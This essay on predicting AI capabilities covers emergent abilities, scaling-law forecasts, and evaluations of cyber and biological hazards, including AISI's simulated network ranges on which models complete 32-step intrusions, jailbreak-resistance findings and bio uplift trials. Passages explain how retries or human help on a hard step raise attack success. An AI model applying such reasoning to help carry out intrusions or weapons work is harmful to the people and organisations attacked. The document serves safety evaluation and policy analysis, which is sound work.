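In the earlier example with 100 steps, the completion rate rose steadily because the gains in per-step reliability shrank. Here the completion rate rises faster as reliability improves. One more point of per-step reliability adds about 1 point to the completion rate when reliability is near 90%, and about 23 points when it is near 99%.

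The same thing happens if we start from the loss. A loss of ℓ on each step means each step succeeds with probability p = e^(−ℓ), so the whole 32-step task succeeds with probability e^(−32ℓ). Every time ℓ halves, the new completion rate is the square root of the old one. Starting from about 3%, it goes to 19%, 43%, 66% and 81%. If ℓ follows a power law, each halving takes the same multiple of compute, and the completion rate rises sharply even though the reductions in loss keep getting smaller. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a demonstration of the general result that an ability made up of smoothly improving skills appears suddenly because their success rates multiply.

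The steps in a real task are not equally hard. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step task and gets 31 steps right 99% of the time, but the remaining one right only 5% of the time. It completes the task about 4% of the time. If it learns the hard step as well as the others, its completion rate jumps to 72%, while its average success rate per step rises only from 96% to 99%.

A model also completes more tasks if it can correct its errors. If it notices a failed step with probability d and then gets one more try, its success rate per step goes from p to p + (1 − p) · d · p. With p = 90%, a model that never notices its errors completes 3% of tasks, one that notices half of them completes 16%, and one that notices all of them completes 72%. A model that learned to check its own work could therefore complete far more tasks without getting better at the individual steps. This assumes that a failed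 step does no lasting damage, which may not be true for an intruder who sets off an alarm.

Errors can also be correlated, because a model that struggles with one step of a task may struggle with the others. Suppose 80% of target networks are easy for a model, which gets 99% of steps right on them, and 20% are hard, where it gets 54% right. The average per step is 90%, as in the second row of the table, but the model completes 58% of tasks instead of 3%. If the share of easy networks rises until the average is 95%, it completes 66%. The surge mostly disappears, and multiplying the average success rate across steps would have badly underestimated the model at the start.

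### Jumps that average out

Suppose 100 abilities each switch abruptly from failure to success, but at different amounts of training compute. If 10 switch on during each tenfold increase in compute, the average rises by 10 points each time, in a nearly straight line. If 20 switch on during one tenfold increase, 10 during the next and 5 during the one after, the average flattens. The last 5 appear as abruptly as the first 20, and a dangerous ability could be among them.

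*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which uses discrete skills to help explain the shape of the loss curve, includes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The overall loss fell as a smooth power law, but the loss on any single puzzle stayed high until the network or its training set reached a certain size, then dropped.

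The pattern was less clear when the same researchers examined Pythia, a family of open models, on ordinary text. Some predictions improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes, probably because they drew on several skills. So skills learned abruptly can add up to a smooth curve, but the abilities of real language models don't seem to consist entirely of such skills.

A smooth average can also hide jumps within one training run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose loss fell at the same time. This grouping separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying, because examples that involve carrying also depend on other skills. They found carrying only after splitting each example's loss according to the direction in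 which the model's parameters were moving.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out that, oddly, a model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not, and warned that this makes the consequences of releasing a model hard to anticipate. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples of such abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

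GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition and subtraction below 13 billion parameters, or four- and five-digit problems below 175 billion. Even the full-size GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture, later scored well above chance.

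Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring methods created most of the jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the scorer accepts the answer only when all L tokens are right, accuracy is about p^L, the same formula as for the 32 steps. A smooth rise in p then looks like a sudden new ability. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

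"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether such jumps come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of fully correct answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. Larger tests also showed that the small models' accuracy had never been zero. On a 100-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score exactly 0% about nine times out of ten.

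"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. The paper also shows that a harsh enough scoring rule can produce an "emergent" ability in image models.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved at model sizes where accuracy was still close to chance. They thought hidden gradual improvement was an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

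One objection is that some jumps still appear when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, during training. It measured accuracy, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. All three started to improve only after the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level.

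Another objection is that a small network may be unable to do some tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without enough layers. No scoring rule can reveal partial progress on a problem that the network cannot represent. It is much less clear whether many real abilities have such a strict minimum.

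Smooth scoring doesn't guarantee predictability either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely the probability of the right answer followed training compute on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions, but for only about 40% when they compared the right answer only with the other available choices. Switching to the Brier score did not make performance more predictable.

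A larger model can give the right answer a higher probability and still get the question wrong, because the probabilities of wrong answers change too. Suppose the right answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20, while a tempting wrong answer's rises from 0.05 to 0.25. If the larger model picks the more probable of the two, it will now choose the wrong one. To predict its accuracy, a forecaster has to predict both probabilities.

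The dispute over emergent abilities is partly about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use the word for any ability that nobody trained a model to have. For anyone trying to anticipate a dangerous ability, the label matters less than whether measurements of smaller models would predict it.

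### Differences between training runs

Since 2025, researchers have added a third explanation, that chance decides which training runs acquire an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that could add the 40-digit numbers and one that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

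A developer who trains only one model at each size doesn't see the gradual rise in the success rate. If 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next, there is a 49% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like a sudden jump. There is a 21% chance that both succeed, a 21% chance that both fail, and a 9% chance that only the smaller one succeeds, so that the larger model seems to have lost the ability.

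The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by their loss, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the split. They found a similar split in a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, after randomising its last layer and retraining it with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A version three times the size always scored around chance or better. But the smaller model's copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this is limited evidence about more substantial abilities.

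Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such sudden changes inside Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. One task was continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some small models never learned it, but all those with 160 million parameters or more did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In each model that learned the task, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny, then rose sharply between two saved versions.

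The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer uses. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components, called attention heads, from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, which gave the earlier version most of the ability. This is good evidence that some sudden changes are real events inside the network, but the tasks were simple and the models were thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones.

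### When harm requires the whole task

Even if all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump in scores, it may still be the right way to score a harmful task. An intruder who completes 30 of 32 steps but never reaches the data hasn't stolen it. The smooth curve for single steps and the sudden rise in completed attacks would then both accurately describe the same models, but only completed attacks would result in stolen data.

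The mirage argument is still useful because it suggests that evaluators can get early warning by measuring the steps separately, though they would have to measure them very precisely. If a model's success rate per step is 98%, give or take one point, the formula gives a success rate of 38% to 72% on the 32-step tasks. Estimating the per-step rate to within one point would take about 750 single-step attempts, and the forecast would still depend on how correlated or correctable the errors are.

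Attackers can also make the jump happen earlier. In the example with one very hard step, a person who does that step for the model raises the completion rate from 4% to 73%. An attacker who can retry after failing can use an even less reliable model. At 19% per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, and at 3% the chance is still about 29%. So harm could begin well before a model reliably completes the task alone. Harm that builds up from partial success, such as leaking some of a company's files, would rise more smoothly as models improve.

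### Predicting an average and predicting a single task

If jumps in single abilities cancel in an average, the average should be much easier to predict from compute. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this with 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They first fitted the loss L as a function of compute, then fitted the share of wrong answers as

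Err = ε − k · e^(−γL),

where ε, k and γ are constants. From smaller models, they predicted the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute to train. They did this for three collections of training text. The table shows how far each prediction was from the true error rate, as a percentage of that rate. If the true error rate is 20% and the prediction is 30%, for example, the figure is 50%.

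| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average was off by less than 3% every time, while the median error on single tasks was about 17%. If errors on 17 tasks were independent and about that large, averaging would reduce them to roughly 4%, so cancellation alone could explain most of the difference.

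The near-perfect figures for the average probably overstate how accurate the predictions are. When Gadre and colleagues left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They also chose the 17 tasks because a model with 0.154 billion parameters scored at least 10 points above chance on each of them. This excludes tasks that small models can't do at all, which are the ones where a sudden jump would matter most. They report that adding tasks near chance did not invalidate their results for the average, but forecasting a hazardous ability requires predicting when a model will first succeed at a particular task, which is harder.

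### Forecasts that get worse as the index rises

A particular skill can even decline as general ability rises. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked about 30 models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster but may then collapse, such as cases in an epidemic. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an ECI of 114, to Claude Opus 4.6, with 155. For each forecast, a model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

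One set of questions came from simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which empires grow and sometimes collapse. Models with a higher ECI made better forecasts for the nearest dates (rank correlation +0.67) but tended to make worse ones for the furthest dates (−0.42). The 95% interval for the second correlation, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero. But the same reversal appeared in 1,339 real series of measles cases from American states between 1928 and 1962, where the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

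The more capable models recognised the growth and raised their upper estimates accordingly. For example, two models might give 90% values of 5,000 and 100,000 while cases are rising fast, but the epidemic then subsides and ends at 2,000. The penalty for overshooting is a tenth of the distance, so the first model's penalty is 300 and the second's is 9,800. If the question had been whether cases would exceed 1,000, both models could have said yes with equal confidence and received the same score. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, models with a higher ECI did better (+0.45). Here the scoring rule reversed the direction of the trend, a stronger effect than the one in the dispute over emergent abilities.

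The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics but +0.61 in series that grew in a straight line before falling, so a collapse alone was not enough to make it negative. Within Meta's Llama 3.1 family, both greater size and post-training made forecasts of the simulated epidemics worse, which suggests that the result doesn't come only from comparing different companies' models.

Merrill and colleagues also found this effect in data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen those cases because the trend was known to have broken, and they did not find it for influenza. When they told the models which country's COVID-19 cases the data showed, the more capable models did better again, although similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. METR's time horizons also grow exponentially, and that growth could stop, so a more capable model asked to extrapolate them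 might put too much weight on continued growth.

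## Cyber and biological abilities measured against general capability

Models' knowledge of dangerous subjects tracks their general ability about as closely as their other knowledge does. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored 26 chat models on general ability using twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the first principal component of the results, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. The paper then tested whether the models ranked similarly on various safety benchmarks.

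One of those benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Its rank correlation with the general score was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues print these as negative numbers because they count a lower WMDP score as safer. For the 21 models whose training compute they could establish or estimate, the correlations with compute were between 0.83 and 0.91. A typical benchmark among the twelve ordinary ones would correlate with the first component at about √0.708, or 0.84, so the three hazard tests tracked general capability about as closely as ordinary benchmarks do.

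Resistance to misuse did not improve with general ability. Ren and colleagues tested the models against three kinds of jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The correlation between general score and resistance ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

The WMDP correlations support the third premise of the reassuring argument, that hazardous abilities rise with general ability, but they show only that past models rank in a similar order on both. Whether the next model crosses a threshold depends on how much it improves, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. Suppose five models have general scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and hazard scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60. The rank correlation is 1, but the first four models' scores give no reason to expect a hazard score of 60 from the fifth.

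The wide range of models also makes the correlation look more useful than it is. Ren and colleagues' sample runs from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. A developer deciding about a threshold is comparing a few leading models of similar ability. If the spread in general ability shrinks to a fifth while the scatter of hazard scores around the trend stays the same, an ordinary correlation of r becomes

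0.2r / √(0.04r² + 1 − r²).

For r = 0.86, the correlation among the leading models would be about 0.32, so general ability would account for only about a tenth of the variance in their hazard scores.

WMDP also tests a model's knowledge, but an attack depends on what the model can do. Evaluators have measured practical ability more thoroughly in cybersecurity, where they can give a model a simulated network and see how far it gets.

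### The wording of the cyber thresholds

OpenAI's policy has two cyber levels. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". "Critical" covers finding and attacking unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and devising and carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets given only a high-level desired goal". Google DeepMind has a single threshold, for a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which collected the wording of these policies, reports that Anthropic put off deciding whether to set one in an earlier version of its policy and dropped the category in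 February 2026, though it still tests for cyber abilities.

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues connect the two with a formula for expected yearly harm from one type of attack:

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $100 million if every attacker uses it, but only $5 million if access controls limit it to 500 of the attempts. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so it could meet OpenAI's definition while falling short of Google DeepMind's.

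### How fast cyber ability has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber time horizons much as METR measures them for software, but at an 80% success rate. It uses a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, and it timed experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested that spring, then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

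Lyptus Research, a safety research company, made a separate estimate using METR's method and ten professional security experts. Its results, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, appear below with AISI's estimates and AISI's interpretation of METR's software data.

| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
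| AISI, November 2025 | not stated | 8 |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 5.7 |
| METR, software tasks | since late 2024 | 4.2 |

The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The measurements of the newest models are much less certain because only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. A model that never fails on the longest tasks could have a horizon of a day or a month, so the results show that the two models beat the trend but not by how much.

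Until spring 2026, cyber ability grew at about the pace implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon on METR's software tasks doubles with each rise of about 4.5 ECI points, and the index has been rising by about 14 points a year. That implies a doubling every 3.9 months, slightly faster than AISI's 4.7 months or Lyptus Research's 5.7 months for cyber tasks. The comparison is rough because it assumes that hacking tasks follow the same relationship as software tasks, and because AISI's 80% horizon is stricter than the 50% one. But linear growth in the index and a doubling of cyber horizons every few months can describe the same progress.

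### Complete attacks on a simulated network

The tasks in AISI's suite each test one skill, while its cyber ranges test whether a model can combine skills into a whole attack. The 32-step range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. The model starts with access to the network, which has no defenders.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete attack, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) and published the results with its doubling times. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a range that simulates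 an attack on industrial equipment, and Zero Energy, a harder network that AISI built afterwards.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
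| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts don't measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6's true success rate may be above zero. The difference between three and six successes could also be chance. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure. It rose by 6, from half the attack to about two thirds, while complete attacks went from none to almost a third of attempts. An attack whose steps must all succeed produces this pattern without any sudden change in the underlying skills.

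The step counts don't show why a weaker model stops where it does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, with the best closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the self-contained tasks. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and its overall result was closer to that of Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

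Open models' lag of four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability is close to the four or five months by which the open model Kimi K3 trailed OpenAI's models on the ECI. This is some evidence that cyber ability and general ability spread together, although the two lags come from different models and AISI warns against extending its result to other abilities.

### What a larger token budget adds

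A model's score also depends on how much inference compute the evaluator allows, usually measured in tokens. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable, but this is a low limit for recent models. AISI found that around 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite required at least 10 million tokens, and some required 50 million. GPT-5.5 failed only one long task under the 2.5-million-token limit, and it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

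AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular, a security company, that reached the same conclusion. It found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. On The Last Ones, models were still completing more steps as the budget approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that they would go further with more. Newer models also gain more from each increase, so a small fixed budget understates the difference between generations, and does so by more as models improve.

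These budgets cost little compared with the work they replace. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. Ord may be right that gains from inference need exponentially more compute for the economy as a whole, but an attacker could increase the Opus budget more than twentyfold before it cost as much as the expert.

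At these prices, a threshold test limited to 10 million tokens shows only what a model can do for a few dollars.

### Zero Energy

AISI reported the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, contains no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models received only a goal and found their way in by forming and testing hypotheses, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

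GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

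Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and disabled a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. It was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern organisation. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

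AISI nonetheless calls its results a floor on the models' abilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. The floor applies to what the models can do inside the test, so it is compatible with the caveats about how closely the test resembles a defended company. The strongest evidence is the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that presumably faced the same simplified network and never succeeded.

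Six months earlier, in June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, had found that leading systems were still far from dependable attackers. They could exploit real flaws and move through internal networks, but their results varied widely between runs, they had trouble with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and they set off warnings when a network had defences. The study predates the Astra models, so it may describe the field just before the change that AISI measured. The difference may also show that results depend heavily on the range used. Nobody has published results for the Astra models on both AgentCyberRange and AISI's tests.

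### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, describes this as a precaution. When AISI ran GPT-5.3-Codex on The Last Ones, the model never completed the attack, even though the network had no defenders. A model can also qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, but OpenAI did not wait for proof of either ability.

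In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that it had. The Zero Energy results came three months later and offer some independent support. Devising new ways into a protected network from only a stated goal is close to the second half of the Critical definition. How close depends on whether a network without human defenders counts as "hardened", which the definition does not specify.

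The ECI showed little sign of this. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5 and only slightly above the trend. The best score rose by roughly 11 points in the seven months between OpenAI's two announcements. Under the relationship for software tasks, that rise would make the time horizon about five times as long. This is a large increase, but the index doesn't show at what point a model would go from failing on Zero Energy to succeeding every time.

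Neither the index nor cyber abilities were slowing down, so anyone who used the index to judge whether cyber abilities were slowing would have been right. The index would not have shown when those abilities would reach a dangerous threshold. The evidence is worse for the fourth premise of the reassuring argument, that thresholds lie well above present abilities. In OpenAI's judgement, that premise stopped being true for its highest cyber threshold in September 2026. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, but warns that its measurements can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

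### Biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

In biology, the thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps people cause harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic's to identify models that "significantly help" individuals deploy weapons of mass destruction. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could do without the model. A test given to the model alone can't measure that difference directly. Evaluators have used tests of knowledge, tests of practical problem-solving, and trials that compare people with and without a model.

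The first hazard tests were knowledge tests such as the biology part of WMDP, and the leading models now score close to the ceiling on them. Their link with general ability is the best established of any hazard tests. A high score shows that a model knows what a well-read student of the subject knows. Much of that is in textbooks, so the score is weak evidence of how much the model adds to what people can already find.

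Troubleshooting tests are harder because they require working out what went wrong with an experiment and what to do about it, which scientists mostly learn through practice. The best known is the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which has 322 questions, many with images, on practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

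Scores on the test have kept rising since then, and unlike the knowledge tests, it still separates strong models from stronger ones. The comparison with experts shows that models have become better at giving practical advice, at least in writing, as their general ability has grown. It doesn't show that a model can replace a virologist, because the experts were answering someone else's questions on paper, whereas in a laboratory they can re-examine the sample, repeat the experiment or ask a colleague. A novice might also not know what to ask, or be unable to supply the photograph or measurement the model would need.

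### Trials that measure uplift

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources such as web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* defines the result as a ratio,

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it),

so a value of 1 means that the model made no difference. It recommends a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything. If people without the model can't do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. The proposal treats this as a warning in its own right, since the model has made something possible that was impossible before.

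Anthropic has used this kind of ratio in its own trials, where graders score plans written by people with and without a model. Two successive trials gave ratios of 1.82 and 1.97, but a later one gave a lower ratio even though Anthropic's models had become more capable. The way the ratio is calculated could explain at least part of such a fall. If scores run from 0 to 100% and the group without the model averages 50%, the ratio can't exceed 2, however good the model is. The ratio can also fall while people with the model improve, if the comparison group does better too. For example, if average scores with and without the model rise from 59% and 30% to 66% and 40%, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.65.

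*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for having too few participants, lacking control conditions and using methods too different to compare. It argues that evaluators should worry more about missing a dangerous model than about raising a false alarm. It suggests trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. A difference between 1.82 and 1.97 is far smaller than that, and with small groups it could easily be chance.

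A written plan is also only part of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks doing a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of a dangerous project. One group could use leading models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

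These percentages represent four of 77 people and five of 76. The uplift ratio is 0.79, but with so few successes a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore rules out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. The result is specific to novices and to models that are now more than a year old. People with some training might gain more, because they would know how to act on good advice.

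### Why physical steps can hold uplift down

Test scores can rise for years while uplift hardly moves if the model helps with a part of the project that was not the main obstacle. Suppose a project has five stages. The first is finding and understanding the right information, which novices with internet access manage 90% of the time. The other four require work by hand, and novices succeed at each with probability 50%. The chance of completing the whole project is

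0.9 × 0.5⁴ = 5.6%.

A model that answers every question perfectly raises success at the first stage to 100% and overall success to 6.25%. The uplift is 1.11, and improving the model's knowledge further can't increase it. In general, perfecting a stage that people already complete with probability p can multiply their overall success by at most 1/p. The model's score on a knowledge test could therefore rise from 40% to 95% while the trial would show almost no uplift.

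By the same arithmetic, the ratio could rise quickly if models began to help with the practical stages. Suppose a model also raises novices' success at each of the four hands-on stages from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing the project is then 0.6⁴, or 13%, and the uplift is 2.3. A trial would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, about three times as many as the 2026 trial had. Low uplift in one generation of models is therefore not a safe basis for predicting low uplift in the next.

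Some features of laboratory work slow improvement in its practical stages. A novice may not notice a mistake until an experiment fails days later for no obvious reason, and each new attempt takes more time and materials. The model has only the novice's reports to work from. In a cyber attack on a simulated network, the model carries out every step itself, gets the result at once and can try again for a few cents. This difference probably explains much of why cyber results moved from partial to complete attacks within a year while the laboratory trial found no clear effect. The advantage in cyber could shrink if models gain better access to the physical work, for example through video or automated laboratories.

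The gap between scores and uplift also makes it hard to set a numerical threshold for biology. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply to biology the expected-harm formula they had used for cybersecurity, but concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a quantitative minimum. For cybersecurity, they could start with estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime, around $500 billion, and results on the 32-step range, though they describe their values for most of the other quantities as illustrative.

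### Declaring a threshold met as a precaution

Developers have dealt with this uncertainty by acting before they have proof. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, mainly because of concern about biological and other mass-casualty weapons. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold that requires those safeguards, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

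If unnecessary safeguards would do harm C and missing a dangerous model would do harm L, it makes sense to add the safeguards whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds C/L. If L is 50 times C, any probability above 2% is enough. A developer that follows this rule will often declare that a model has crossed the threshold when it turns out not to have.

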